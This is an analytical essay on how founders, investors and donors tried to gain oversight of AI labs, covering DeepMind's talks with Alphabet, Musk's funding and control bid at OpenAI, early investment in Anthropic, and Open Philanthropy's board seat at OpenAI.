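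Money was the other weakness, so the founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside. Hoffman pledged $1 billion. The money could have funded a separate DeepMind if Alphabet agreed to one, or perhaps a new start elsewhere if it refused. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted more than ten years, even without the income from Alphabet.

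The threat was still less credible than the sum suggests. DeepMind had yet to find four-fifths of the money, and the rest was only a pledge, which might not be paid in full. OpenAI had announced pledges of $1 billion at its launch, but Musk gave only about $38 million. DeepMind's costs were also growing quickly, and outside Google it would have had to buy the computing power that its owner had been providing. Hoffman was an odd backer because he was also backing OpenAI.

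Google could use money to discourage DeepMind's founders and staff from leaving. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their salaries and share awards and those of their staff, according to ABS News Service, and they stayed. DeepMind spent £200 million on its staff that year. A source told Hodson that Alphabet also made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the 2014 sale. Hodson expected Hassabis to stay anyway because of his relentless focus on the work, and wrote that money interested him only as a means to it. The raises mattered more for the researchers Hassabis would have needed to take with him, because they now had more to lose by leaving.

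The founders also looked for a legal form that would keep any single owner from controlling AGI. They called it a "global interest company". The name seems to echo the community interest company, a form in English law for businesses with a social purpose. Such companies must keep most of their assets for that purpose, and a public regulator oversees them. English law had no equivalent statute or regulator for a global interest company, so the protection would have had to come from DeepMind's own constitution and its contracts with Alphabet.

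In 2018 the two sides reached a second term sheet, under which Alphabet would give DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. This was three times what the founders had hoped to raise outside Alphabet, and the average of $1.5 billion a year was about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. Alphabet probably would not have discussed such terms if it had thought the founders were bluffing. But the proposal also meant that DeepMind would depend on money from the company it wanted to be independent of. Alphabet did not go on to make a binding commitment to pay. Such a commitment would have let DeepMind defy Alphabet for a decade, after which it would have had to find another funder or ask Alphabet for more.

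### Two smaller trials of outside oversight

While these talks went on, DeepMind tried outside oversight on a smaller scale. In February 2016 it set up a health division under Suleyman. The division's main product, Streams, was an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. The work required access to hospital records, so Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British medicine and technology. Its members included Richard Horton, editor of the Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who chaired it. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. The members were unpaid and free to speak in public.

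Unlike the AGI board, the health panel operated openly, but it had no power. One member, Mike Bracken, asked Suleyman to give the panel the authority of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board and vote. Suleyman scoffed, according to several people who spoke to Hodson, and Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of the exchange. Huppert defended the panel, arguing that its members' freedom to speak made it a more radical form of governance than a board seat bound by confidentiality.

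Huppert's argument works when a company would rather drop a plan than be embarrassed by it. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and five days later news emerged that DeepMind's health division would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for other products, so the transfer may not have broken the literal terms of the promise. But the panel could not stop the transfer, and its freedom to speak publicly did not deter Google from ordering it.

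Google announced its own ethics board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and make recommendations. More than two thousand Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

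Google alone had chosen the council's members and could abolish the council. It could probably have abolished any panel that lacked a contract or a vote. The staff had no formal role but had more effect in a week than the council ever did, which supports Hodson's view that DeepMind's best leverage was its researchers. But staff can block something visible, such as an appointment, much more easily than they can make an owner give up control of a subsidiary.

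### How the talks ended

The people most involved in the talks changed in 2019. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that DeepMind placed Suleyman on leave in August after controversy over some of the projects he led. He later moved to Google. In December Page and Brin stopped running Alphabet, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took over. Page had been DeepMind's main sympathiser at the top. According to *Book review*, Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Pichai did but were too inactive to offset his focus on the nearer term. This is a plausible reason the 2018 deal failed, though AI was also becoming more valuable to Google's ordinary business, and any chief executive might have hesitated to let the company's best lab go.

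In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* that Google had ended the talks the month before. Her report, which Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes, describes a video call on which Hassabis told staff the effort was over. The founders' proposals had included a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Hassabis also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

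Olson's reporting is hard to reconcile with Hodson's suggestion two years earlier, in 2019, that the 2014 agreement might let Hassabis build AGI "right under Google's nose but beyond its control". If the founders had believed this, they would have had much less reason to spend years negotiating for independence. They may have wanted protection for systems that fell short of AGI, which the agreement apparently did not cover, or they may have doubted that anyone could enforce it. In either case, Hodson's source probably overrated the contract. Mallaby dates both term sheets before Hodson's article, which strengthens this reading.

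Mallaby's account also differs from the longer version of Metz and colleagues' account, in which the founders tried to leave in 2017, received more money and stayed. Mallaby dates the most generous offer to a year later. The pay rises may have given Google more time without settling the dispute. Olson's and Mallaby's accounts are easier to reconcile, but they give different impressions of Alphabet. Olson describes a parent company that negotiated for years and then refused, while Mallaby's two term sheets suggest that it twice came close to agreeing. But Mallaby relies heavily on Hassabis, who might remember a deal as closer than it was. Olson relied on people familiar with the talks, some of whom may have been disappointed by how they ended. Without seeing the term sheets, outsiders cannot tell whether Alphabet ever meant to sign.

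DeepMind did keep a review process, and by 2022 its Institutional Review Committee was meeting every two weeks, according to Fortune (2022), often enough to affect particular projects. But the committee could not overrule Google, which owned DeepMind. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him more say over Google's AI than he had ever had, but it ended the separate company that Project Mario was meant to protect.

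The ban on military use publicly outlasted the ethics board. In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes a recent spate of Pentagon deals across the industry. It is unclear whether the 2014 condition still binds Google, because neither side has released the contract. The founders may have agreed to change the condition, or it may have covered only technology that DeepMind developed as a separate company.

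## Investors and donors who sought a say

DeepMind's founders could set conditions for Google because the sale needed their consent. DeepMind's investors had much less bargaining power, although some had invested because they feared AGI.

Someone who buys shares in a start-up gets votes in proportion to their stake, plus any other rights the founders agree to at the time. These may include a board seat, which brings early news of plans and budgets, or a veto over a sale. The majority can outvote an investor who has no veto, and a start-up's constitution often lets the majority force small shareholders to join a sale.

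Donors get no shares, and American charity law gives them little power over a gift once they have made it. The exception, according to Fortune (2026), is fraud, where the donor has to prove that somebody lied at the time of the gift. Otherwise, a donor who wants a say has to rely on the charity hoping for another gift. The threat to stop giving works best when the charity has no other source of money.

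### Early money in DeepMind

Tallinn made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. He was sceptical about the danger from AI until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky that March in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He later invested more than $100 million in over a hundred start-ups, and said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care".

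Jaan Tallinn corrected a forum post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, by writing that his fund had joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. That stake was worth a little over $5 million at the price Google paid. Tallinn also served on DeepMind's board, which gave him far more access than an investor with 1 per cent would normally have. But he had not seen the details of the negotiations with Google, and he did not have enough votes to stop the sale. He could try to persuade the founders, but they already shared his concern, and nothing in the public record credits an investor with the conditions they set.

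Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work, according to Isaacson. When he heard that Google wanted the company, he tried and failed to raise the money to buy it himself. His shares let him watch DeepMind, but like an outsider, he needed a rival bid to keep it from Google.

### The billion dollars that OpenAI announced

Musk had much more leverage at OpenAI, because he co-founded it and supplied most of its early cash. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued, Musk said this would sound "hopeless" and suggested announcing $1 billion, adding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." By March 2024 the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about a seventh of the sum it had announced. To keep his promise, Musk would have had to give several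 hundred million dollars more.

At the trial, Musk's donations to OpenAI were usually put at $38 million, though his own lawyer had earlier given a total of about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2017 Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash, and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had given nothing. Brockman recorded the complaint at the time in notes that appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

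By then Musk, the lab's main donor, was giving enough to keep OpenAI running but not enough to pay for the lab its leaders wanted to build. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk was giving $5 million a quarter, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI had to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible. Sutskever thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman's upper estimate of what the lab needed for 2018 was $150 million, while Musk's donations came to $20 million a year.

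### Musk's bid for control

Everyone involved agrees that Musk and his co-founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017. Musk testified that he had no objection to one that served the nonprofit and capped investors' profits, according to WYSU (2026). The founders disagreed about who would run it. In August, Altman suggested equal shares for himself, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, but Musk refused, according to Lopatto's (2026) trial report. Brockman testified that Musk became so angry at a meeting that month that he expected Musk to hit him, according to Mint.

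Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he proposed that he would appoint four directors and his co-founders would hold three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". He added that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

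In court Musk defended the plan as temporary, saying initial control made sense if he was "providing almost all the money", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. He compared it with Tesla, where he once had a majority and now owns about 15 per cent, Ortutay reported. OpenAI replied that nothing guaranteed he would ever give up his majority. Altman told the jury that in his experience founders rarely give up power over a successful company. He also recalled that he and the other founders had asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while in control. Musk said he might leave it to his children, Gold and Delouya reported.

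Musk's email supports OpenAI on this point. Under his rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. With four seats, Musk could have kept the board at seven indefinitely, and nobody could have removed his appointees without the consent of most of them. The plan let him decide when to give up his majority, though he may well have expected to lose it.

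Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that the terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that it made no sense to guard against a dictatorship by Hassabis while making another one possible. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on course for AGI. This is a serious objection to relying on resignation as a safeguard, because a lab near its goal can lose its best people and still reach it. They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich within two or three years had kept them from raising the problem earlier.

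Nine minutes later Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". OpenAI says Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs. In October Shivon Zilis, acting as Musk's go-between, relayed what he wanted as proof of commitment to the nonprofit: two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues if they left. They never accepted these terms. Musk's threat failed because another donor filled the gap and because his co-founders already believed they would need far more money than he was giving.

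### What had OpenAI promised him?

Musk testified that he knew about the early for-profit talks but that Altman reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming* (2026). Altman replied to the angry email of 20 September that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This supports Musk's account of the mood, but Altman's reply did not promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

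Brockman's notes from November 2017 are more damaging. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.) He also wrote that they wanted Musk out, and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why it would be wrong to accept Musk's terms and then go back on them, and that nobody accepted them. The full passage does concern a hypothetical conversion, so it does not prove that anyone had lied by then. The passage is still awkward for OpenAI, which created a for-profit arm without Musk sixteen months later.

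Musk claimed he gave money to OpenAI on the condition that it publish its code as open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Savitt told jurors there was no record of either promise. The open-source promise is especially doubtful, because Sutskever had written to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and Musk had answered "Yup". A written gift agreement could have settled both points before Musk gave any money, when his bargaining position was strongest.

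### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

After the talks collapsed, Musk proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla. OpenAI says this would have given it a $1 billion budget immediately. But Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest possible return, and the staff did not want to work there. Early in 2017, according to OpenAI, Musk had already asked the lab to send people to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy.

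On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He warned that unless things changed and he became much more involved, he would cut his involvement to "near zero". He said goodbye to the staff on 20 February and told them he would work on AGI at Tesla.

Musk's messages from these months are about money, speed, control and Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so Musk may have written about safety elsewhere. But on this evidence Musk, who was the lab's largest donor and had given partly out of fear of AGI, mostly used his influence to push it to go faster.

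Musk left OpenAI without a vote or equity. OpenAI says it later offered him equity in its for-profit company several times and that he declined. Zilis, who joined the board in 2020, kept him informed of its decisions, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Musk still had a source inside the lab, but he could compel it to act only by suing, and by 2024 it was too late to sue.

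### Anthropic's first investors

Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. Tallinn had met him regularly at OpenAI and had offered to pay for safety research there, but never put money into the lab. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn told Semafor that he had mixed feelings, because he welcomed a safety-focused lab but one more lab also meant "proliferation".

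He wanted somebody he trusted to represent his worries on the board, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser instead of taking a seat himself. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got the seat. A director can ask questions that a shareholder cannot and votes on the company's largest decisions, but one director cannot carry or block a decision alone.

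A much larger sum came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to effective altruism. According to Unchained, FTX paid $500 million for about 8 per cent of Anthropic, four times what the first round had raised. Amodei later said he had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

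The shares then belonged to a bankrupt company whose managers had to raise as much as they could for its creditors. In March 2024 they agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that the largest buyer, at nearly $500 million, was a fund with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi. The trading firm Jane Street took almost $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity took about $44 million. Within a few years, the biggest block of shares bought by anyone in effective altruism had passed mostly to ordinary financial investors. The shares carried no votes, but if they had, the buyers might have gained those too.

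### Does concerned money displace indifferent money?

Suppose a lab wants to raise $100 million and a worried investor offers $10 million of it. If other investors would have supplied that $10 million, his money doesn't make the lab grow any faster. But he is in a poor position to demand a veto, because the founders could have managed without him, and the investors he displaced can buy into the next round or finance a competitor. If nobody else would have supplied the money, the founders need him and he can ask for real rights, but his investment gives the lab an extra $10 million to build AI with.

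Displacing indifferent investors therefore achieves little when capital is plentiful, unless the new investor gets rights that they would not have used or would have used badly. When capital is scarce, the investor may gain real influence, but must weigh it against how much his money speeds up the company. Tallinn was aware of this tradeoff. He told the podcast Manifold that he invested to have a voice and displace people who did not care, but that he tried not to accelerate the companies and so was "always like a small investor". However, small stakes seldom come with strong rights, and leading a $124 million round is hard to reconcile with being a small investor.

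Capital was probably fairly scarce for Anthropic in 2021, before ChatGPT had shown investors how much AI companies might earn. If so, money from the AI safety community helped the lab grow sooner. Capital was no longer scarce by the spring of 2023, when Google had invested $300 million, more than double the whole of Tallinn's round. Any investors indifferent to safety whom he had kept out therefore had ample opportunity to invest later.

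Tallinn's influence over Anthropic also proved limited that spring. The company did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company never signed petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". When Manifold's host asked whether he had gone to Anthropic and told Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he had not tried, "because that wouldn't work".

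He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, and said it could have released Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. The delay is the best evidence that backing Anthropic did some good, but it is weaker evidence that investors influenced the company, since its founders were worried about safety before they raised any money.

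## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the board seat that came with it

When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, Musk was still the lab's largest donor and sat on its board as a founder. Open Philanthropy was a newcomer and received a board seat as part of the grant.

### The terms

The foundation promised $10 million a year for three years. It gave the money as general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other director were responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work.

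According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first approached it about funding for safety research, and the foundation responded with this larger proposal. A grant restricted to safety would have guaranteed some safety work on paper, but a lab that receives such a grant can always move its own money elsewhere. The foundation preferred a voice in how the whole organisation was run.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that nobody can plan well for events ten or more years away. Funding one line of research helps only if the danger takes the form the research assumes, whereas somebody close to a leading lab can respond to whatever happens. This is a sensible reason to fund a relationship with a lab, but it makes the grant hard to judge afterwards, because the donor can claim to have gained the ability to respond whether or not an occasion to use it ever came.

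Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for close study of the policy problems AI might raise, for high-quality basic research, and for alignment research as long as there was promising work to do. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The foundation also hoped to connect the lab with groups such as Bostrom's institute in Oxford. None of these aims involved slowing OpenAI down, and good basic research would probably make its systems more capable.

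Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply after three years, when it would consider renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or how Open Philanthropy itself thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far OpenAI's leaders agreed with it about AI risk. Renewal would be justified only if OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing that risk, or if Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

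Karnofsky was Dario Amodei's housemate and was engaged to Amodei's sister. OpenAI's tax filing for 2018, summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, lists Amodei as research director on a salary of $384,167. Karnofsky served on the board unpaid. Because of his ties to Amodei, he probably heard more about the lab's work than most outside directors would, but he was badly placed to judge Amodei's performance or to act as a neutral party if Amodei and Altman fell out.

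### How many months $30 million bought

The $30 million grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced at its launch, but a much larger share of the money that arrived. Tax filings show contributions of about $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group in effective altruism, also puts the total by 2019 at $130 million. If OpenAI received the full grant in those years, the grant made up about 23 per cent of all donations, not far short of the $38 million that Musk gave.

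The filings also allow a rough estimate of how long the money lasted.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Months of spending covered by $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | 10.7 |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 4.2 |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 2.3 |

When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, OpenAI's last full year of accounts was 2016. At that year's rate of spending, $30 million would have covered 32 months. At the 2018 rate, it would have covered seven. If one instalment arrived each year, the first two covered about six and a half months of spending in total. The third can hardly have mattered, because it would have come in 2019, when OpenAI created its commercial arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

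The first two payments may have mattered a good deal. OpenAI's net assets were $7.1 million at the end of 2017 and $2.2 million a year later. Without the foundation's $20 million, and with everything else unchanged, OpenAI's liabilities would have exceeded its assets by almost $18 million at the end of 2018. It would have had to find other donors, spend less or turn to investors sooner.

Altman's testimony in 2026 fits these figures. After Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial. OpenAI raised just under $50 million of its $100 million goal in 2018. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was among the major donors.

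In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because the lab had other significant sources of money. That was true when it made the grant, but the main source was Musk. He complained that November of having to provide 70 per cent of the cash, and the foundation's $10 million was 30 per cent of the year's contributions. If Musk's figure referred to the same year, he and the foundation were paying for practically everything. His withdrawal left OpenAI more dependent on the foundation than either organisation had probably expected.

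### What OpenAI would have done without the grant

One of the funders, apparently Moskovitz, defended the grant several years later in an online discussion among effective altruists, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero. This is surely right, since the lab had been open for more than a year before the grant. It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done with less money.

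He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised more and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that the original donors might have given more. He remembered Altman inviting the foundation to join in and being quite relaxed about whether it did. He doubted that the grant had sped up AI at all, and hoped it had slowed AI down.

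One critic asked why OpenAI would give away something as seemingly valuable as a board seat if it could easily have raised the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy answered that young companies routinely give seats to their main backers and want to be on good terms with them. That is true of start-ups, and it suggests that OpenAI neither regarded the seat as a great sacrifice nor expected Karnofsky to cause much trouble.

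Another critic argued that even a little extra money could matter because frontier research depends partly on luck. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors, a lab that can afford 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such result. Another 30 attempts raise that to 73 per cent. OpenAI's donations up to 2019 were roughly $100 million without the grant and $130 million with it. The critic acknowledged that 30 more attempts would add almost nothing for a lab that really had $1 billion. The odds are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether OpenAI actually had its famous $1 billion.

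The funder thought the comparison was bad, because a lab running out of cash only has to persuade somebody to pay for the next year or two, at whatever price, rather than produce a result worth $1 billion. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, where investors had put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the rest of its founders' pledges.

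The trial weakened that last argument. Musk conceded that he had spoken of committing up to $1 billion, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), and he had stopped his regular payments by the time OpenAI needed the money. The comparison with Vicarious is more convincing. OpenAI had well-known researchers and its Dota 2 bot, so it could probably have raised tens of millions from investors.

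The grant probably changed OpenAI's timetable by months, though it is unclear whether it sped the lab up or slowed it down. The money let the lab run more experiments in 2017 and 2018. It may also have let the lab delay creating its for-profit company, whose investors later paid for far larger experiments. Either effect looks small compared with that of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, which was more than thirty times the size of the grant.

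### Was endorsement the real price?

Some people thought the foundation had got a bargain, since $30 million was only 3 per cent of OpenAI's expected endowment. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously public backing from the main funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

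He was worried mainly about someone who, a year later, would be deciding where to put resources to make AI safer, and not much about people who already followed the subject. This newcomer would see OpenAI among the foundation's safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If the other safety organisations the foundation funded, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not speak out about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would mistake their silence for a consensus.

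The commenter Aceso Under Glass replied that Ben Hoffman was treating the grant purely as a social manoeuvre, and asked why OpenAI would need Open Philanthropy's approval when it had famous founders and all the money and talent it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and been willing to give him a board seat for free, but charged for it to make it easier to turn other organisations away. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true and compatible with his account. The commenter also suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found no other group able to absorb it. Hoffman answered that this would contradict the foundation's explanation, which gave the partnership as the main reason for the grant.

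Another reply identified a weak point in his argument, which was that the billion was only pledged, so $30 million might be a large part of the cash OpenAI could actually use. He accepted that this was plausible but said it left the foundation with a worse problem, because if the grant did make OpenAI substantially bigger, the foundation was paying to expand a lab that, in his view, was making AI more dangerous.

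The tax filings support the commenter on the facts. Open Philanthropy supplied almost a quarter of OpenAI's contributions, so the grant was too large to suggest that the foundation must have given something besides money for the board seat. But OpenAI could have valued the foundation's endorsement as well as its cash, so that part of the argument still holds. The foundation also faces the question of what its money helped to build.

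The endorsement's effect is harder to establish. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a 2024 discussion, Fowler wrote that what he had seen at conferences and on job boards suggested the relationship had led people to work at OpenAI. Another participant argued that those who spent years there making AI more capable had contributed far more than $30 million's worth of help. If so, the endorsement could have mattered more than the grant. But Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI before the foundation funded it, and the lab's reputation and salaries would have attracted many of the others anyway.

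### What Karnofsky's seat achieved

In early 2023, Patel asked Karnofsky about grants that might do harm, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place.

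This is a defence of OpenAI, and the lab could deserve it whether or not Karnofsky had served on its board. He said less about the seat. He said it had let the foundation help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time" and take part in early decisions. He thought there had been benefits, but did not name any decision he had changed.

The funder was not much more specific. He was unsure what he could legally share, and noted that it is hard to show what any one director has changed. He said Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another participant remembered hearing an Open Philanthropy researcher say that the seat had led to good changes that she could not describe because of a nondisclosure agreement. This account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot check it.

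Directors have to keep board discussions private, but OpenAI could have let Karnofsky disclose any success that reflected well on the company. It had good reason to do so once critics began accusing it of neglecting safety. The lack of any public example is therefore mild evidence that the seat did not produce large changes.

In the discussion that Fowler began, Wei Dai criticized Karnofsky's response when somebody told him in 2022 about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Karnofsky had replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used such agreements and that he had not signed one. Wei Dai pointed out that Karnofsky could have asked his contacts at the lab or the director there who came from effective altruism. Wei Dai concluded that if the foundation had paid for inside access, it had used that access terribly.

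Karnofsky had left the board by then, and outside directors do not usually read employees' exit papers. It would be unfair to judge his whole term by one reply. Still, agreements that silence departing staff are a governance matter, and they would have hidden the kind of warning that a safety-minded director needs. If OpenAI was already using them during his term, he seems to have missed something important within his role as a director.

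The deeper review was due in 2020, but the foundation had not promised to publish it. By then OpenAI was even more clearly a leading lab than in 2017. Filings show that all donors together gave the nonprofit only $2.7 million that year and about $3,000 in 2021, so the foundation did not renew its support on the old scale. This reveals little about what the foundation thought of the partnership, since OpenAI now had investors, but it does mean that the foundation could no longer use the prospect of another large gift to influence the lab.

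### How Karnofsky left and Toner joined

Karnofsky's conflict of interest became much worse when Dario and Daniela Amodei left to start Anthropic. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a press report that the scientist who left to form the company, evidently Dario Amodei, first went to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They left after the attempt failed, according to three people familiar with it. A director with a strong interest in safety might have made a difference in such a dispute, but Karnofsky, who was on the board at the time, could not have backed the researchers without appearing to favour his own family.

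Karnofsky remained on the board for some months after Anthropic's founding. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the dates from archived web pages and tax filings. Helen Toner joined on 8 September 2021. Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela, was helping to start a competitor. OpenAI issued no press release about his departure. Readers of *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, an online discussion from that time, worked it out when the lab's website listed Toner and no longer listed him. He has since disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

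Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group on technology policy, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber inferred from this connection that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat, which is plausible but unproven. Loeber also assumed that the foundation's seat was permanent. One of his readers objected that the deal had run for only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced the board to accept her. Karnofsky's description of a seat "for a few years" supports the reader.

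Toner had none of Karnofsky's family ties to the lab's research leaders, which made her more independent but perhaps less well informed. She later said that Altman could offer an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever the directors raised a concern (Fortune, 2024).

One participant in the discussion that Fowler began argued that losing the seat destroyed the value of the deal, and was surprised at how little effort had gone into keeping it. In 2017 the foundation could have asked for the right to name Karnofsky's successor. OpenAI might well have agreed, if Altman was as relaxed about the seat as the foundation remembered. By 2021 the foundation's money no longer mattered to the lab, and the foundation had nothing comparable to offer. When Toner lost her seat in November 2023, Open Philanthropy had no claim to it.

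## OpenAI's nonprofit board and capped-profit company as a safeguard

When Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, it oversaw a research charity. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company under the board's control because it wanted to raise billions from investors without letting them decide what happened to AGI. By the time Toner joined the board in 2021, Microsoft had invested at least $1 billion in the company. OpenAI's leaders could set up this structure without an owner's permission because a charity has no owner, while DeepMind's founders spent years asking Alphabet for something similar.

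### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI needed the money mainly for computing power. Its 2020 language model, GPT-3, took more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The letter also puts the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions, which is hard to believe, since Microsoft had invested only $1 billion by then.

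The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits without managing anything. The charity was the general partner, and OpenAI's investors and employees were limited partners. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a later version in which the charity still controlled the business, but through a holding company and a company it owned called OpenAI GP LLC. As general partner, the charity could tell the company directly what to do, as 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* points out. A majority shareholder in an ordinary company usually has to replace the directors first.

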